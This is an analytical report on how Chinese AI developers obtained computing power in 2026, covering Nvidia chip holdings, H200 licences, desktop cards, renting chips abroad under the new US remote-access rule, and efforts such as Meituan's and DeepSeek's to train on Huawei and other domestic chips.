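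Lack of money is not holding Tencent back. Its capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan and would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing, which means those payments came to 86 billion yuan. Tencent counted them in operating cash flow, where companies normally record payments for services, so much of the money may have gone on rented computing.

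In these statements, Lau has never said how many chips the company holds, and he has a reason to reassure investors. His admission of a delay is more credible than his earlier assurances because it was bad news for shareholders.

### ByteDance

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao models, may well hold the largest share of the stock. Three people with direct knowledge of its purchases told The Information that it bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company (*China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*). Two of KrASIA's sources on the rush to buy H20s also named it among the most aggressive buyers. Neither article gives the number of chips ByteDance received.

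Some of these chips may be idle. Two ByteDance employees told The Information that Chinese regulators had blocked the company from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, leaving it with chips it couldn't use.

ByteDance trained Doubao, one of its leading models, on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to Financial Times reporting described in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

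On 5 December 2026, Zhu Wenjia, a manager of ByteDance's Seed research team, said that the company had pretrained its open Seed-OSS models, released in 2025, entirely on Chinese chips. UDN's *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐* (2026) adds that ByteDance plans to train larger models on them. Zhu was describing finished work, which is better evidence than a plan. The plan for larger models suggests that ByteDance still trains its biggest ones on other hardware.

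ByteDance is also shifting its budget toward domestic chips. EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* reported a 160 billion yuan plan that included a test order of 20,000 Nvidia H200s at about $20,000 each, subject to approvals. Those chips would cost about $400 million and do as much arithmetic as about 130,000 H20s. By May, ByteDance had raised its planned spending by at least 25% and given domestic chips a larger share, according to Feng (2026), *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. If the increase applied to the original 160 billion yuan, the new total was at least 200 billion. The reported figures come from unnamed sources.

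The company also wants its own chip. In February, Reuters' sources said it was negotiating for Samsung to make 100,000 of them in 2026 and eventually up to 350,000 a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's Loss Is Samsung's Gain* (2026).

### Alibaba and Baidu

Alibaba has a large cloud business and one of China's best-known model families, Qwen. It trained Qwen on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to the same Financial Times reporting. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Alibaba and Moonshot rely more on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. The number of chips Alibaba holds inside China is therefore a poor guide to what it can train, and the new American rule puts more of its training at risk.

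Alibaba also has a chip division, T-Head. ChinaTalk estimates that T-Head has sold about 470,000 chips, equivalent to 70,500 H100s, or nearly a third of the computing power of all China's H20s. It shipped about 256,000 chips in 2025, according to industry figures in Tom's Hardware.

On an earnings call in November 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said T-Head's chips could already support the training of "ultra-large-scale" models. He expected production to ramp up only in 2027 or 2028, which he said would give Alibaba more control over how quickly it updates its models. Wu thought it was too early to say how the American rule would affect Qwen, but warned that cloud revenue growth could slow to between 30% and 45%, a gloomier forecast than Mitchell's for Tencent. By Wu's account, Alibaba's problem for the next year or so is how many chips T-Head can make, which is a separate question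 from whether those chips are good enough for the largest training runs.

Baidu was one of the four companies that placed the large Nvidia orders of August 2023, but it was not among the three that tried to buy a million H20s in early 2025, so its share of the newer chips is probably smaller than theirs. It also turned to Huawei early, ordering 1,600 Ascend 910B chips in 2023. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, that order was equivalent to only about 540 H100s.

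Baidu's chip subsidiary, Kunlunxin, has sold an estimated 200,000 chips, equivalent to 25,800 H100s, some of them to outside customers. Pretraining Ernie 5.5 Flash, which Baidu released in 2026, would have taken about 1,050 H800s for 90 days. That is the raw computing power of about 4% of the Kunlun chips sold. Baidu could have trained the model on a small part of its own production if the chips worked together well enough, but this estimate doesn't show which chips it used.

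### Huawei

The United States put Huawei under export sanctions in 2019, so the company could not openly order A800s, H800s and H20s as its rivals did. It trains its Pangu models on Ascend chips, which it designs itself.

Huawei sells AI chips to its rivals. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers have acquired about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. Together they equal about 700,000 H100s, more than three quarters of the computing power of all domestic chips. The estimate doesn't separate the chips Huawei sells from those it runs itself, and any it keeps for its Pangu models leave fewer for waiting customers.

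For a while, buying from Huawei also carried a legal risk. In May 2025, new US guidance described Huawei's Ascend chips as likely to violate export controls, and companies that used them without a licence could face penalties, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025). Companies with large businesses abroad, such as Tencent and Alibaba, had much more reason to worry than Huawei, which was already under sanctions.

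### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of H800s, and changes to the rules on overseas data centres cannot cut off its access to those chips. Its total chip holdings are uncertain, partly because it may have trained V4 on Blackwell chips whose owner is unknown.

DeepSeek is turning to Huawei for chips to serve its users. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. The order could take more than a year to fill, because shortages of advanced memory and other parts may limit Huawei's output of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026. Neither company has confirmed the plan, according to Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*.

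Huawei's specifications give the 950DT about half the 8-bit arithmetic speed of an H100 and the same memory speed as an H20. The full order would therefore be about 81,000 H100-equivalents, some 40 times the cluster that trained V3. Huawei designed these chips partly for training, but DeepSeek doesn't currently plan to train on them. This conflicts with the earlier report that DeepSeek would train V5 on Ascend chips, unless DeepSeek plans to use a different Ascend model or has changed its mind.

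Moonshot mostly rents its chips. A person familiar with its operations said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all access to overseas computing power. Since it would still be releasing models, Moonshot must expect to find some chips in China, though other companies would be looking for them too.

Z.ai also rented most of its research computing, but it has since completed a data centre designed for Chinese processors, which gives it a partial alternative.

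### Nvidia chips for training, domestic chips for inference

Most of these companies keep their best Nvidia chips for training and use H20s and domestic chips to serve users.

The reason is partly technical. A slow chip or an unreliable program delays a whole pretraining run, but a fault in chips that serve users interrupts only the requests those chips are handling. Engineers also have less to adapt, because they only have to run a finished model on the new chip. Eugene Lee, the Hong Kong engineer interviewed by Nikkei, thought domestic chips could partly replace H20s for small and medium-sized models, but that large models would be harder to run and improve. It is less clear whether domestic chips can also take over training.

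Companies don't always follow the usual division of H20s for inference and A100s and H100s for training. The research firm Omdia found that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent used their H20s mainly for internal projects, including training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, according to TechIntelPro's *Omdia*, a summary of the firm's report. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* describes a trade in second-hand A100s and H100s, which dealers rebuild into inference systems. Small batches of used chips in uncertain condition make a poor training cluster, but they can still run inference.

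The Chinese government has pushed companies towards the same division. After the United States allowed H20 sales to resume in July 2025, Chinese regulators raised data security concerns and effectively banned purchases. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in December, after President Trump said he had eased the controls on the H200, Beijing had still not let Chinese companies buy it, partly to protect Chinese chipmakers. ByteDance's larger budget for domestic chips in 2026 was partly a response to Beijing's call to use them.

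The reported measures apply to new purchases and new data centres, so companies can keep running their existing Nvidia clusters. They therefore fill new data centres with domestic chips and continue training on the older American ones. This suits Beijing, because Chinese chipmakers get large orders for work their products can already do. But the companies lose computing power, since ByteDance cannot use chips it bought but is not allowed to install for either training or inference.

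The division is hardest on companies that own few chips. Omdia found that the big three used their H20s mainly for themselves and offered few to cloud customers, and in 2025 Tencent openly put its own needs ahead of renting chips out. A start-up that wanted good Nvidia chips for a training run was unlikely to be able to rent enough from the largest owners in China, so it had good reason to look abroad.

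## Buying new American chips and renting them abroad

Apart from smuggling, Chinese companies had three main ways to get more American computing power in 2026. They could buy Nvidia's H200 under an American licence, buy desktop graphics cards that need no licence, or rent chips in data centres abroad. Beijing held back most of the H200s, the desktop cards are much weaker than data-centre chips, and in November Washington restricted large-scale renting.

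### The H200 and the Hong Kong backlog

The H200, in effect an H100 with faster memory, is two generations behind Nvidia's newest data-centre chips. The United States barred its sale to China until December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it, after a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and AMD argued such sales help American national security.

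In January 2026, BIS set the terms for selling the H200 to China. It would judge each application individually, subject to security conditions, and the US government would take 25% of the value. The government collects this share as a tariff (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips first enter the United States, where the tariff applies, and then go on to China. AMD could sell its MI325X on the same terms.

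Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter. The figures come from records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released in November. The table gives the largest approvals listed in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026).

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
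|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | about 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |

Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 chips, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, while Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they requested. The orders are listed as "not shipped", probably because the records end in May, before Beijing had let any of the chips in.

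Beijing was much more cautious. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to The Standard's summary of a report by The Information. The total might be fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first for inference.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first Nvidia H200 deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) reported that in practice this meant Hong Kong, which does not have enough power to run them.

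By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Running them all would take about 840 megawatts if each draws 700 watts, like an H100, and the server and cooling double that. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips on the mainland, and smaller numbers had arrived through intermediaries.

The chips in Hong Kong amount to 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than all the American chips China had bought legally by the end of 2025 and about five times its stock of H800s. Even the small quantities that Beijing let in are useful. At 35% of peak speed, 10,000 H200s would deliver about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, nearly three times the compute DeepSeek needed to pretrain V4-Pro.

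But the figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Business Today puts this at 2.2% of the company's data-centre revenue, up from less than 1% in the previous quarter, when Beijing first allowed sales, so sales in that earlier quarter were probably below $1.1 billion. At about $20,000 a chip, the price in ByteDance's planned test order, the two quarters account for at most 175,000 H200s. The rest may be chips that Nvidia had sent to Hong Kong but not yet recorded as sales, or the sources' figure may be too high.

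### Why each government held back

Beijing does not want to depend more on American technology, and its purchase limits also protect orders for Chinese chipmakers. Recent events support the worry about dependence. Washington allowed sales of the H20 to China and then stopped them, and on 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

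But this is a stronger argument against relying on future deliveries than against accepting chips that have already arrived. An H200 in a mainland data centre would keep running even if Nvidia never shipped another. Nvidia's halt doesn't remove the chips in Hong Kong either. US export rules already treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining obstacle that Reuters' sources described was Beijing's approval.

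Holding the chips back has raised prices on the mainland. By the end of October, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, more than five times the official price, while hundreds of thousands of H200s sat across the border.

In Washington, there was pressure to sell less. Mast published the licensing records to show how much BIS had approved. More than 30% of the approved chips were for firms the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Some were listed only after BIS had approved their licences, but Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. Nvidia answered that the reviews had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

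### Desktop cards

In September 2026, Nvidia unveiled the RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card for professional desktop computers. Nvidia can sell the card in China because American rules are looser for desktop products. The 2023 limits on performance density apply to chips designed or marketed for data centres. A desktop card can generally go to China without a licence if its arithmetic score is below 4,800. Its memory and links must also be slower than the H20's to avoid the limits Washington set in 2025.

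A card scoring just under 4,800 would do about 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 0.3 of an H100. If the RTX Pro 5500 is that fast, three million of them would equal about 900,000 H100s, as much as the whole stock of American chips that ChinaTalk counted. This is an upper estimate, because Nvidia may have set the card's speed well below the limit.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* reports that, in early tests, ByteDance and other companies found they could pretrain small AI models on large numbers of these cards linked together. The information comes from three people with direct knowledge, whom Liu interviewed for *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* in The Information. They gave no model sizes or speeds. A model small enough to fit on a few cards needs little communication between them, so the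 tests are weak evidence that the cards could train a model with a trillion parameters.

The RTX Pro 5500 has less and slower memory than a data-centre chip. A model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would fill the memory of about 100 H800s before storing any intermediate results, or about 200 cards with half as much memory. Slower memory also keeps the arithmetic units waiting for data, so the cards would probably reach a lower share of their peak speed than H800s do. The companies testing them have asked server makers to improve the cards' performance.

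Slower chips can work with slower links. At the ratio of computation to communication that DeepSeek calculated for V4-Pro, a card doing 300 trillion operations a second needs about 49 gigabytes a second of link speed. One 400-gigabit network card, the kind DeepSeek gave each H800, carries 50. Communication inside a server is more of a problem. Desktop cards usually lack the dedicated links that join data-centre chips, so they exchange data over the server's general-purpose connections, which are not much faster than that network card. DeepSeek's method of sending a token to a machine once and copying it over fast internal links would therefore save much less time.

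A cluster of weaker cards also breaks down more often because it needs more of them. Pretraining V4-Pro in 90 days at 35% of peak would take about 3,600 H800s in 450 servers, or 11,900 weaker cards in nearly 1,500 servers. At the interruption rate of Meta's recent 32,000-chip job, the H800 cluster would be interrupted about once a day and the weaker cluster more than three times a day. At the higher rate of Meta's older Llama 3 run, they would be interrupted about 1.7 and 5.6 times a day.

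Reports of how many cards Chinese companies have ordered vary widely. In October 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million, with a combined list price above $35 billion. On 2 December, The Information put orders from all Chinese companies at more than 10 million. Both reports could be right, since they cover different groups of buyers. However, Nvidia plans to make only 6 million cards over the next one to two years.

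Companies probably don't expect to receive and pay for as many as 10 million cards. At about $11,000 each, that many would cost $110 billion, nearly four times ByteDance's planned capital spending for 2026. Buyers who expect rationing have reason to ask for more than they need, as the three largest did when they requested a million H20s in early 2025.

Their interest in the card still makes sense. If it reaches 0.3 of an H100's performance, matching the arithmetic of one H100 costs about $36,000. That is nearly twice the official price of an H200, but about a third of what an H200 costs in a server on the mainland's unofficial market. Because the sale is legal, Nvidia can also honour its warranty.

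Both governments could still stop the trade. Beijing might not let companies buy the cards in bulk, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Nvidia was developing a rack to hold 256 of them but paused the project while it waits for guidance from Washington and Beijing. Selling such a rack would make it harder for Nvidia to argue that the card is not a data-centre product.

### How renting abroad worked

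Chinese developers could rent chips without bringing them into China. A data-centre company in a country such as Malaysia bought Nvidia servers and installed them there. A Chinese developer then paid for time on the servers, sent its code and training data over a network, and copied back the finished model. The developer could use Blackwell chips this way, although Nvidia could not legally sell them in China.

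The arrangement depended on a gap in the October 2023 rule. That rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, so ByteDance and Alibaba couldn't buy the chips for their own data centres abroad. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rule didn't expressly cover a foreign company that kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

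Demand moved to China's neighbours as a result. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, out of proportion to the size of their economies. Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, but the National Law Review points out that companies had less reason to smuggle chips while they could apparently rent them legally.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips amounted to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the American chips in China. This estimate is very uncertain because cloud companies seldom publish their customer lists. The rented chips were probably more useful for training flagship models than the comparison suggests, since a developer renting abroad could choose the newest chips in large linked clusters instead of H20s.

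The Information reported that Moonshot had agreed to pay $150 million for access to Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, but scrapped the agreement in November 2026, according to The Business Times. At $3 per chip-hour, that would rent about 5,700 chips for a year. Blackwell chips may well cost more, but even at twice that rate the money would cover about 2,850, more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

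### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. Subsidiaries are classified by the location of their ultimate parent company, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese.

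The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on shipping chips. In the rule itself, BIS also gives a military reason, its fear that models trained on rented chips could support weapons development, cyber-attacks and espionage.

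Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at a total arithmetic score of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s (95 servers), which score about 15,800 each, or about 330 Blackwell B200s, which score 36,000 each.

At 35% of peak speed, 760 H100s deliver about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. At that rate, pretraining would take five months for DeepSeek-V3, about 14 months for V4-Pro and 14 to 29 months for Kimi K3. A cluster at the threshold is therefore large enough for experiments, small models and serving modest numbers of users, but not for training a competitive flagship model.

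A developer can't easily avoid the limit by spreading one training run over several sites. The limit applies to each data centre or to a group of "linked" data centres, which BIS defines as sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single unit. Sites training one model together would almost certainly count as linked. Separate jobs at unconnected sites, which could include much of a company's research and inference, might stay below the limit. But the limit appears to cover all the Chinese customers at a site together, so several of them would have to share 760 H100s.

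**Chips already abroad.** The rule also requires a data centre's owner to get a licence if the centre imported chips for local customers and later starts supplying large amounts of computing to a Chinese company. An operator that was already doing this when the rule took effect must get a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports. VOA reports that BIS guidance of 1 December sets the deadline at 17 February 2027.

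BIS will consider each application on its merits, so it could allow some arrangements to continue. But Nvidia says the H200 licence reviews took more than half a year. If BIS takes as long to review data centre applications, operators will not have their licences by February. An operator could keep serving Chinese customers without a licence, but it would risk losing its supply of Nvidia chips.

BIS now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires a licence for shipments to the United Arab Emirates, except in transactions between preapproved companies.

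**Exceptions.** The rule leaves some activities outside its licence requirements:

- Chips going to the five countries don't need the new country licence if the company receiving them has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in the United States and the supplier meets reporting requirements. A licence is still necessary if the chips will supply large amounts of computing to Chinese customers.
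- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that the exemption covers only systems that don't generate content, and that companies must make a submission to BIS to use it.
- Qualifying shipments that were already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived by 21 December 2026.

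The exemption for recommender systems matters most to ByteDance and Tencent. A company could in principle move these systems abroad and free chips in China for training. China's data rules restrict moving data about Chinese users abroad, so the exemption is more useful for services such as TikTok, whose users are outside the country.

Suppliers must ask data centres whether their customers include Chinese companies, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as "knowledge", so a supplier can't avoid responsibility by not looking closely. A licence is also necessary when a data centre uses its chips to train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). This stops a Chinese developer from simply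 hiring a foreign company to run the training.

### Whether the rule will hold

Lawyers dispute the legal basis for BIS's position. BIS maintains that some of the rental arrangements had been illegal since 2023, because chips "for an entity" in China included chips whose computing power went there. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. That makes it harder for the agency to argue that it already had the power.

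Government agencies may also have disagreed. WilmerHale sees a sign of this in BIS's announcement, which credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. The rule is interim, and companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the threshold or the definition of linked sites.

The rule has already changed how suppliers behave, even if a court or BIS later softens it. The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. That instruction went further than the rule, which allows shipments under licence and exempts qualifying American companies.

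Moonshot has been looking for computing power to rent in Europe, according to people familiar with its plans. European countries do not need a country licence, so data centres there can get new chips more easily. But the threshold for Chinese customers applies there too, and Moonshot would need far more than 760 H100s to pretrain another model the size of K3 in a few months. Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

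### Chips that stay and chips that can disappear

The table compares how much each route could supply and how long a company could rely on it. The figure for desktop cards assumes that Nvidia makes all 6 million, that every one goes to China, and that each is as fast as the export limit allows.

| Route | Potential computing power (H100-equivalents) | Main obstacle | If the rules tighten further |
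|---|---|---|---|
| H200s in mainland China | tens of thousands delivered officially | import limits set by Beijing | they keep working |
| H200s in Hong Kong | 600,000 | Beijing's approval and Hong Kong's power supply | they may never reach the mainland |
| RTX Pro 5500 | up to 1.8 million over one to two years | production, Beijing's approval, weak memory | delivered cards keep working |
| Chips rented abroad | about 1.03 million | American licences | access can end at once |

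The H200s would stay useful longest. Chips delivered in late 2026 could run into the early 2030s if they last five years, by which time most of the A100s would probably have failed. The H200s would also run the same CUDA software and much of the same code as the H800s that companies already use for training.

Renting costs less at the start but leaves the customer with no chips when access ends. Moonshot's $150 million would have bought 7,500 H200s without servers at the official price, and those chips would have lasted several years. At October's unofficial mainland prices, it would have bought about 1,300, servers included. A start-up without Beijing's permission to import H200s therefore had a strong reason to rent, even if it knew that Washington might block such rentals.

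If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, their total computing power would fall from 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by ChinaTalk's estimate, to about 1.8 million. They would probably not lose all of them, since BIS may grant some licences and small rentals remain legal. But they would have to move much of their overseas training back to the American chips they already own, which also serve users and run experiments. Letting in the H200s from Hong Kong would replace nearly 60% of the lost computing power, and Beijing could approve that without new American licences if the existing ones cover the final buyers.

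## Whether Chinese chips can take over training

The American chips in China are ageing, and both governments have made them hard to replace. This would matter much less if Chinese chips could take over the largest training runs, because owners could then move their old Nvidia chips to lighter work. Chinese chips would have to be able to train a large model, tens of thousands of them would have to run together for weeks without constant breakdowns, and Chinese factories would have to make enough of them.

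Until recently, few Chinese developers tried to train models on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on domestic chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024. The table lists the main claims since then.

| Model | Chips | Pretraining on domestic chips | Who says so |
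|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Huawei Ascend | no evidence; "part" of the smaller version's training | Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V5 | Huawei Ascend 950 | planned for 2027 | unnamed industry sources |
| LongCat-2.0 | about 50,000, probably Huawei's | the whole run | Meituan |
| Seed-OSS | Chinese, maker unnamed | the whole run | a ByteDance manager |
| Next Qwen | Alibaba's T-Head | under way, share unknown | Alibaba's chief executive |

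### DeepSeek and Huawei

Hours after DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. Reuters journalist Baptista noted that DeepSeek did not say whether it had trained V4 on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's technical report covers both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but the speedups it gives are for running the model, not training it.

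Most of the evidence suggests that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Nvidia chips. In February, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not explain how the government knew (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). Will DePue's later analysis of V4's leftover starting values is separate evidence that the model was trained on Blackwell chips.

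Huawei's statement can still be true, because "training" includes post-training. In a leaked talk with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that that number of chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training.

Others have post-trained V4 on Huawei chips. According to the Shenzhen government, a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs post-trained V4-Pro (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a smaller run, in which 128 of the same chips adjusted all of V4-Flash's parameters over 800 steps with no invalid numbers or skipped steps.

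The smaller run shows that the software works, but it is weak evidence of reliability. It processed at most 840 million tokens, while DeepSeek pretrained V4 on more than 32 trillion. It also used only eight servers, which would run for nearly two months between interruptions at the rate Meta reported for its recent training job.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

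DeepSeek now plans to try again with V5. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the Ascend 950 as the core hardware for the run, and *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), from a Russian technology site, says the plan covers pretraining. Liang called training on domestic chips one of the company's biggest strategic bets and said it must succeed, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026). He expected Huawei to deliver the chips between the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027.

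The plan may be compatible with Bloomberg's report on DeepSeek's 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. In its summary of the report, Hardwareluxx writes only that DeepSeek won't train on them at first, so DeepSeek could still use them to train V5 later in 2027.

### Meituan's run on 50,000 chips

Meituan's LongCat-2.0, released in June 2026, is the best evidence that domestic chips can pretrain a large model. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, with about 48 billion active for each token, making it almost the same size as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Meituan states in the model card, *LongCat-2.0*, that it did the full training run on specialised AI chips, using more than 35 trillion tokens. That comes to about 10^25 FLOP, also close to V4-Pro. Meituan says problems with the model never forced it to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

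Meituan hasn't named the chipmaker. Because each chip had less memory than an H800's 80 gigabytes, Cunningham suspects Huawei's 64-gigabyte Ascend 910B or something similar. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* (xyzlabs) reports that others suspect the newer 910C. A 910C contains two processors with 64 gigabytes each, so both guesses would fit if Meituan counted each processor as a chip. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that Meituan worked on handling errors in HCCL, Huawei's library for moving data between chips, which makes Huawei a likely supplier.

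Meituan's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the chips' peak speed pretraining used. The cluster processed just over a trillion tokens a day, so pretraining took about 35 days. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, each of the 50,000 chips did about 67 trillion useful operations a second. That is 18% of the 910B's 16-bit peak speed, about half the 35% that DeepSeek reached when training V3 on H800s.

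Each chip therefore did about a fifth of the work of one of DeepSeek's H800s, and the whole cluster did the work of about 9,600 of them. Chinese companies legally bought 12 times that many H800s. Meituan has shown that a company can replace a large H800 cluster with domestic chips if it can get about five times as many.

The evidence on reliability is thinner. Meituan says it cut the cluster's daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised the share of peak speed its chips reached 1.5-fold, but it gives no baseline for either. It hasn't published how much time it lost to failures and restarts. Still, if the throughput figure is right, those losses were small enough for the run to finish in weeks.

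LongCat-2.0 is a good model but not a leading one. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 59.5, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 58.6 and well behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2. On independent benchmarks, it performs at around the level of Google's smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Cunningham. Meituan's short experience with AI models may explain this more than its chips do, because a model's quality also depends on its data and design.

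### Alibaba's next Qwen

On its November earnings call, Alibaba said it was training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips. In Ganglani's account of the call, Eddie Wu said the chips could already train ultra-large models. But in Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), he expects them to be able to do so by the first quarter of 2027.

Neither account makes clear whether T-Head's chips are doing all of the pretraining, part of it or only later stages of training. If they could handle all of Qwen's training, the new American rule on rented chips would hardly affect it, but Wu wasn't yet sure of that. Alibaba also has a reason to praise the chips, because it plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

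T-Head has probably sold enough chips for such a run. Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At the 18% of peak performance that Meituan seems to have reached, a run of that size would occupy about 72,000 T-Head chips, or 15% of those sold, for 90 days. But many of those chips are busy serving cloud customers, and T-Head hasn't published evidence that so many can work together.

### The cost of leaving CUDA

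A company that moves from Nvidia to Huawei also has to replace CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has its own compiler, library of fast routines and software for moving data between chips. PyTorch can pass each operation to either system, so simple code moves across fairly easily.

The code that makes a large run fast is much harder to move. DeepSeek's engineers designed their 8-bit arithmetic and data-transfer schedule specifically for the H800. For an Ascend chip, they would have to rewrite both, check that the results match, and tune the new code until the chips stop waiting for data.

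Debugging can take longer than rewriting. Blablová and Rahman report that in 2025 developers often complained that CANN was unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move their code. Meituan had to write operations that give exactly the same result every time, compare results bit by bit, and raise the precision of some parts of the model. None of these companies has published how many engineers the work took.

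The gaps affect inference too. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, runs on Ascend chips through a separate version that rewrites large parts of the original. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that this version only partly matches the CUDA one and that the differences change from release to release. Engineers therefore have to keep checking which features work.

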